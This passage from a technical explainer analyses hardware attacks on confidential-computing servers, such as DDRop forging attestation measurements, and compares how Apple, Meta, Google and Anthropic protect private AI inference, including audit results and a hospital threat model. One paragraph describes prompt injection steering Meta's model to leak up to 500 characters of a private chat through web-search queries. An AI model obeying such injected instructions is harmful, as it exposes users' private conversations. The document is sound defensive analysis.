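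De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

| | Debug access to a victim's guest | Forged measurement for the attacker's guest |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The debug setting in the victim's control record | The launch measurement in their own guest's control record |
| Key that encrypts the record | The victim's | The attacker's guest's |
| Effect of the change | Decrypts to random data, with a 50% chance of turning on debugging | Decrypts to exactly what the attacker wrote |
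| What the attacker gains | The victim's memory in plaintext | A validly signed report for software that isn't running |
| Logical integrity mode | Works | Works |
| Cryptographic integrity mode | Blocked | Works |

In logical integrity mode, the processor marks which memory belongs to protected guests but doesn't authenticate the data. The attacker can therefore overwrite the victim's record with data encrypted under the wrong key. The record then decrypts to random data, but the attacker needs only one bit to be right, which takes two attempts on average. Afterwards, the attacker restores the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

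In cryptographic integrity mode, data written under the wrong key fails the authentication check. The check doesn't stop the forged measurement, because the attacker's guest and its control record use the same key. The stale table entries also pass, because they still have a valid code from when the attacker wrote them.

De Meulemeester and colleagues describe logical integrity as the default, contrary to Intel's white paper, so customers should check which mode a machine uses.

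A forged measurement gives an attacker less flexibility than a stolen PCK, because the attacker still needs a server with an interposer to run the false guest. But the victim can be any customer who would accept a report from that server.

The five attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Published | Memory | Cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Module misstates its size |
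| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads ciphertext |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads ciphertext |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Drops writes |

### Are guarded data centers enough?

The usual objection to these attacks is that nobody can walk into a large cloud provider's data center with an interposer. The Ritual essay describes Google's armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, and argues that a bus attack there would involve several people and probably leave traces. The researchers' published demonstrations against real services also used test networks and other non-production systems, where they did not have to get past guards.

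De Meulemeester and colleagues reply, much as Schneier did, that confidential computing is supposed to keep out the cloud provider too. DDRop needs only one short visit, after which the attacker can do everything else through software. They suggest three ways to get that access:

- A technician, administrator or contractor who is allowed to handle the servers installs the device.
- Someone adds it, or swaps in an altered memory module, before the server reaches the data center.
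- A government legally compels the provider to grant access.

Guards do little about the last two. The Ritual essay considers legal compulsion the most serious because it can stay secret. Its example is national security letters, US government demands for records that usually forbid the provider from telling the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Secret demands are therefore routine, but the essay cites no case in which one led to an attack on a TEE.

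The essay also speculates that Intel and AMD keep root keys for every processor they sell, which a government could demand as well. Johnson and colleagues partly confirm this for Intel, writing that it stores a copy of the root key from which it derives a processor's PCK. Someone with that key could forge reports but couldn't decrypt a guest's memory, which is encrypted with different keys.

In remarks quoted in the essay, Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, calls it a mistake to treat the host as completely untrusted. Glaze instead defends the technology on the grounds that it makes compelled disclosure too expensive. The low price of interposers weakens this argument somewhat, but a provider would also risk its business if an employee revealed what it had done.

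The objection is therefore reasonable for a customer who trusts a large provider's security staff and mainly fears outsiders. It fails for decentralized networks, where anyone can contribute a server from home and keep an interposer attached for months. It also fails for customers of guarded data centers if their software accepts attestation reports from machines outside those data centers.

### Proving where a machine is

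Customers can avoid that last problem by checking a server's location or owner as well as its software. The simplest method is to look up the processor in a list the provider publishes, as Rezabek and colleagues suggest. Customers have to check again whenever the provider moves a guest to another machine.

Intel has also specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs an identifier for each server it controls. A small hosting company could use this as easily as Google or Microsoft. According to the Ritual essay, Intel hadn't released the necessary tools in the first half of 2026, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

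At that time, Microsoft's Azure signed a statement that a guest was running on its servers, but Google didn't do so for its ordinary CVMs. Someone could therefore run Google's published firmware on their own TDX server and produce a report that looked as if it came from Google's data center.

The essay *Proof of Cloud* describes a method that combines the guest's attestation with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that identifies the server. The method checks that both come from the same physical machine. Otherwise, an attacker could pair an attestation from their own server with location evidence from somebody else's. A separate industry alliance, also named Proof of Cloud, plans to adopt this approach. When the essay appeared, the alliance relied on people visiting data centers and recording which processors were there.

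All of these methods should stop an attacker who uses a key from an unapproved server, because the key's certificate identifies that server. But they won't stop an attacker who steals a key from an approved server, because the key still works after the attacker leaves.

One reader of the essay asked whether its advice was simply to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that large providers do offer physical protection, but conceded that legal compulsion remains a problem. The reader has a point, because proof of location makes customers depend on the provider, which is often the party they wanted to exclude.

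### Replacing keys and redesigning memory

Customers normally reject vulnerable machines by requiring a minimum firmware version. That doesn't work for bus attacks, which Intel and AMD consider out of scope. Intel has also said that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine.

An operator can replace a key stolen from an Intel server by resetting the server's SGX keys. This gives the server a new identity and invalidates any ownership endorsement for the old one, so customers who require a current endorsement will reject reports signed with the stolen key. It is hard to know when to reset, because an attacker who only reads the bus doesn't alter any data. An operator could reset servers regularly, but should inspect them first, because an attacker could steal the new key through an interposer that is still attached.

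A lasting solution needs new processors, and possibly new memory modules. Bringing back the integrity tree would restore freshness but slow down programs that use a lot of memory, such as language models running on a CPU. *SecDDR* proposes a lower-overhead design that protects the connection between the processor and the memory module. The processor and the module encrypt each authentication code as it crosses the bus, so an attacker can't record a code and reuse it later. The module has to take part in the encryption, so customers couldn't add this protection to existing servers.

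## What do private AI services assume about their adversaries?

Companies that sell private AI can't wait for redesigned memory, so they add their own safeguards to today's hardware. Apple, Meta, Google and Anthropic have each published a design for protecting users' data, but the designs assume different adversaries.

### Whom each service distrusts

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, treats Apple's own engineers as possible adversaries. Its servers, built on Apple's chips, have no interface through which staff could bypass the privacy guarantees, even to repair an outage. In 2026, Apple began moving some of this work to Google's cloud, on Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

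For those machines, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* departs from the usual threat model of a hostile host. Apple includes the host's firmware and software in the trusted computing base and holds them to the same rules as the guest, with published code and no administrator access. It does this partly, it says, because of side channels. If the checks on the host work, the host can run only published software and can't secretly start blocking memory pages or timing the cache. This protects against attacks that Intel leaves programmers to prevent. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

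Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) names three kinds of adversary: insiders with access to Meta's infrastructure, suppliers, and users who target other users. Meta argues that defeating its attestation would take collusion with the hardware vendors, which it puts out of scope. This is too optimistic, because Schlüter and colleagues forged AMD attestation reports without AMD's help, as did Shen and Qin on older chips.

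Some data also leaves Meta's protected environment by design. When the model runs a web search, it sends a plaintext query to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Each query can have up to 100 characters, and each prompt can trigger up to five queries. Users can see the queries and can turn web search off. Prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a message hijack the model, could put up to 500 characters of a private chat into the queries from one prompt. Meta says that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders because its features share nothing with anyone else, but web search does share data. The attacker would still have to see the queries, which is hard for most outsiders but easier for a Meta insider.

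Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) covers rogue insiders, attackers who exploit flaws, and accidental leaks. Its ordinary servers are AMD confidential virtual machines, but the model runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which have no conventional TEE. Google instead uses a "hardened" platform that nobody can log in to, and describes its protection as comparable.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the security firm NCC Group's audit of this Google system. The auditors explain that the user's phone relies on a fixed public key and doesn't check the processor's attestation report itself. One internal Google service holds the matching private key, and another decides which servers may use it. Google as an organization could therefore approve a server that copies everyone's data. The auditors call this power unavoidable because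 Google builds the chips that process the plaintext. That is true of the hardware, but letting phones check the attestation evidence themselves would make it harder for Google to change the software secretly. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect that evidence in a later release.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research rather than a product. Its design is the only one of the four that explicitly aims to protect the model's weights as well as users' data. A small program called the loader decrypts both and passes them to the AI chips, while most of the inference server handles only ciphertext. The loader runs only programs that a secure build server has signed, and a key server gives the loader keys only after checking its measurement.

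Because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, Anthropic relies for now on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. It therefore trusts the cloud operator but distrusts most of its own serving software, which is nearly the reverse of the standard threat model. A separate server handles prompts in plaintext before they reach the loader, so users would have to trust that server too.

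| | Apple | Meta | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main suspects | Own staff, tampered hardware, anyone targeting one user | Insiders, suppliers, other users | Rogue insiders, intruders, accidents | Weight thieves, software outside the loader |
| Trusted | Apple's approval of software, the chip makers, the inspected host | AMD, NVIDIA, and Meta's partners not to collude with it | Google as an organization | Cloud operator, key server, prompt-handling server |
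| Not covered | Software that Apple itself approves for harmful ends, unless researchers notice | Collusion with hardware vendors; web-search queries | A decision by Google to read the data | Hostile hypervisor and physical attacks, for now |
| Protects | User data | User data | User data | User data and weights |

### Hiding who is asking

An attacker who has broken into one server out of a thousand can still target a particular journalist if they can steer the journalist's requests to that server. Apple's term for preventing this is non-targetability, and Meta and Google have adopted it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that it also limits the harm from hardware leaks, since an attacker who can exploit one machine can't choose whose data it handles.

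Meta's version works like this:

1. The phone encrypts its connection to the guest, then adds a second layer of encryption for Meta's gateway.
2. The phone sends the result through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request.
3. The relay removes the address and forwards the rest to the gateway.
4. The gateway removes the outer layer and picks a server without knowing who is asking. Only the guest on that server can remove the inner layer.

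The gateway still has to reject people who aren't genuine users. For this, the phone collects an anonymous token in advance. In Google's system, an RSA "blind signature" keeps the token from identifying the user. Let N and e be the server's public values and d its private one. The phone turns a random token into a number m, picks a random number r and sends m·rᵉ. The server checks that the phone is genuine, then signs what it received:

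(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r (mod N)

The phone divides by r and keeps mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The server never saw m, so it can't connect the token to the phone when somebody later uses the token.

These schemes can also reveal a user's identity in less obvious ways. If Meta gave each phone a different gateway key, the key would identify the user. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that Meta was distributing the keys itself. Fastly now distributes them. Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of requests could unmask some of Google's users under certain conditions, though they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. Some of Meta's features also send data directly once the gateway has chosen a server, which can reveal the user's address. For these features, Meta relies on random server selection,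 limits on retries and a minimum number of servers to choose from.

Relays spread the risk across users but don't remove it. If one server in a thousand is compromised and requests are routed at random, a user who sends 100 requests has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10% chance that at least one reaches a compromised server. Relays do very little to hinder an attacker who will accept any user's data.

### Publishing the permitted software

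Attestation lets a phone check which software is running, but the company that wrote the software could still ship a harmful version. Public logs are meant to counter this threat, which could come from a dishonest insider, an intruder in the build system or the company itself. In 2024, Apple promised to publish the software images of every production build and to have its devices enforce this (quoted in Willison, 2024). A log can't prevent a harmful release, but it leaves evidence that researchers can find.

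Cloudflare runs Meta's log, and the phone checks Cloudflare's signature before sending any data. Meta describes it as a simple log without a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that would help outsiders detect a deleted or rewritten entry. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly. Entries expire after weeks for the guest's basic software and after months for models, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours. Both measures guard against a host that starts an old image with a known flaw.

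Researchers can't inspect everything in Meta's log. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, though it says these contain no code. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the system prompt tells the model to put as little as possible in a search query. Embargoes on security fixes can also delay the release of new software, typically by up to 90 days.

Google publishes hashes of its server software before using the software. An auditor can use a hash to confirm which version they examined, but other people can't use it to learn what the program does.

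### Keeping no data

An intruder shouldn't be able to read prompts sent before the break-in. Meta's service therefore has no database, and the phone resends the conversation history with every request. Meta also turns off the persistent KV cache, so one user can't detect another's prompt from faster replies. Google discards data when the session ends. Apple regularly restarts the inference software that users share, which limits how long an intruder can stay in it.

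Logs and crash reports can undermine these protections because they may contain text from a prompt. Meta exports only log messages that match an approved list, and includes the list in the measured image. Google has disabled memory dumps after crashes, but Anderson and colleagues found that developers could still read the programs' error output. Google says it automatically removes user data from that output, but the auditors could not verify this.

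### Checking the hardware

None of the measures so far stops an attacker who has extracted an attestation key from their own server. To counter this, Meta lists its authorized processors in the Cloudflare log, which should let phones reject a genuine AMD chip that Meta doesn't own. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) had pointed out in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that the original design accepted other people's machines. They also recommended tamper-evident enclosures and records of who has handled each processor.

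Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone shouldn't be enough to pass. The use of Titan suggests that the second vendor is Google. If so, the requirement gives weaker protection against Google itself, which makes the Titan chip and runs the data center. The ledger also can't reveal an interposer attached to an approved server after its inspection.

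### What the auditors found

Meta hired two firms to examine its service before launch. The team from Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Several would have let a hostile host defeat the guest while its attestation still looked valid:

- The guest loaded settings after the measurement, and an insider could have used them to make it run hostile code.
- The guest accepted unmeasured hardware tables from the host, the same weakness that BadAML exploits.
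- The phone believed the firmware version in the attestation report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could pose as new.
- Reports had no proof of freshness. An attacker who broke into one guest once could have reused its report and key indefinitely on a fake server.

Meta fixed all four problems, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). It fixed the last one by adding a nonce to each attestation report. This stops simple reuse of a report, but researchers who later studied relay attacks on attested TLS found it insufficient.

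Hess and colleagues also warned that tokenization might leak users' text through the cache, a weakness that TDXRay later demonstrated on Intel processors. They found that the guests running the models didn't verify the GPU's attestation. According to Meta's current white paper, the guest checks the attestation and shuts down if the GPU fails.

| Audit | Effort | Result | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
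| Trail of Bits on Meta | 12 engineer-weeks | 28 findings: 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 unresolved | Physical attacks, AMD and NVIDIA firmware, Fastly's relay |
| NCC Group on Meta | 115 person-days | 21 findings: 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | Services run by Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and NVIDIA |
| NCC Group on Google | 100 person-days | Timing leaks, possible denial of service, a weakness in the connection protocol; fixes under way | AMD's confidential computing platform, phone apps |

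The eight unresolved findings in the first audit were all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits concludes that the problems came from how Meta built the system rather than from the idea of a TEE. That conclusion is fair for what the team examined, but the audit left out AMD's firmware, which attacks such as Staleus and BreakFAST target.

The audits also go out of date quickly, because Meta releases a new version of its basic guest software every week. The 2025 reviews cover code that it has since replaced many times. Even after a perfect audit, users would still have to trust Meta to some extent. Bakos Lang and colleagues say that WhatsApp's users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in unpublished components, to guard its signing keys and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

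### A hospital on rented machines

Suppose a company serves its own language model to a hospital from rented TDX servers with NVIDIA GPUs. The company wants to protect the model's weights, and the hospital wants to protect its prompts and the replies, which contain patients' details.

The company and the hospital have set things up sensibly. The company rents whole servers, so there are no other tenants, and each guest uses one GPU, so nothing crosses NVLink. The processors have every available fix. The guest allows no remote logins, and the hospital has reviewed the guest's source code and reproduced the build. The hospital's software checks the guest's measurement, the processor's identity and the link between the attestation report and the connection. The company runs its own key service. Both parties trust the cloud operator's guards but fear that someone might take over its hypervisor.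 The guest uses an ordinary tokenizer.

In the table, "hardware" means that the processor and GPU, if they work as intended, block every attack published so far. "Software" means that the protection depends on well-written programs, and "procedure" means that it depends on people following rules. The keys are the key for the weights and the keys for the hospital's connections.

| Adversary | Weights | Prompts | Replies | Keys |
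|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the hypervisor | Hardware | Exposed | Probably exposed | Software |
| Technician with an interposer and control of the host | Procedure | Procedure | Procedure | Procedure |
| Attacker on the network | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Company's own staff | Their own asset | Software | Software | Software |
| Hospital's staff | Software | Their own asset | Their own asset | Software |
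| Intruder inside the guest | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The first row should worry the hospital most because of TDXRay, whose method probably works on replies too. Using a data-oblivious tokenizer and moving the model's embedding lookups to the GPU would change both entries to "software". The keys are safe from the hypervisor only if the guest's cryptographic code doesn't leak them. The weights are safer, since no published attack has copied them from a guest like this one.

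DDRop breaks even an up-to-date TDX machine, so in the second row the hardware gives no dependable protection and security depends entirely on the guards. In the last row, the guards don't help either.

Renting whole servers also reveals which machines to attack for this hospital's data, so a relay would achieve little. If many hospitals shared a large pool of servers, a relay could hide which one was asking, but a single break-in would then expose several hospitals' patients.

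The table also assumes that the company chose the right place for its key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options. The cloud operator's own key service is the easiest, but the operator could use it to decrypt the weights without attacking the guest. A thief who had taken over the company's cloud administrator account could do the same by editing the rule about who may use the key. A service on the company's own machines avoids both problems, but the company has to build it securely and get the attestation checks right. The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the research organization RAND effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

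### If the company owns the building

If the company moves the service to its own data center, the weights become safer because the company no longer depends on another firm's guards or hypervisor. Someone could still bribe an employee, but the company can choose, watch and search its own staff.

The hospital's position gets worse because one party now controls both the guest's software and the machine. Before, the company wrote the software but couldn't touch the machine, and the cloud operator who ran the machine couldn't change the software unnoticed. Now the company's staff can watch page faults from the hypervisor or attach an interposer, so in the row for the company's own staff, the prompts, the replies and the keys for the hospital's connections change from "software" to "exposed". The company also has the weights and query access, which an outside host may lack. A data-oblivious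 tokenizer would still help against the hypervisor but not against the interposer.

The hospital could ask for an independent firm to house the servers and control who enters, which would separate the two roles again. Otherwise it has to rely on a contract and audits, much as it would with an ordinary AI service.

### If the cloud operator is the main suspect

In this version, the company still rents, but both parties think the operator itself may attack them, perhaps under a secret government order. A single adversary now has the access of both the hypervisor intruder and the technician, along with plenty of time and guards who take its orders. Every "procedure" entry in the second row becomes "exposed".

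| Asset, against whoever runs the machines | Rented, guards trusted | Company's own building | Operator is the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hardware against the hypervisor, procedure against technicians | Procedure, under the owner's control | Exposed |
| Prompts and replies | Exposed, or software with a better tokenizer; procedure against technicians | Exposed to the company | Exposed |
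| Keys | Software against the hypervisor, procedure against technicians | Weight key by procedure; connection keys exposed | Exposed |

The operator could use DDRop to give its own guest the same measurement as the company's guest, on a server that the key service has approved. The service would then release the key, exposing the weights.

The company can make this attack riskier for the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the key service offline except when a guest needs to load the weights. An unexpected request would then fail or stand out. However, the operator could wait for a scheduled restart and substitute its false guest for the real one. Inspecting the host's software, as Apple does, would also make the attack harder, but here the operator is the suspected attacker and would be running the inspected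 machines. If the company and the hospital seriously expect an attack, ANSSI's advice to leave the provider applies to both.
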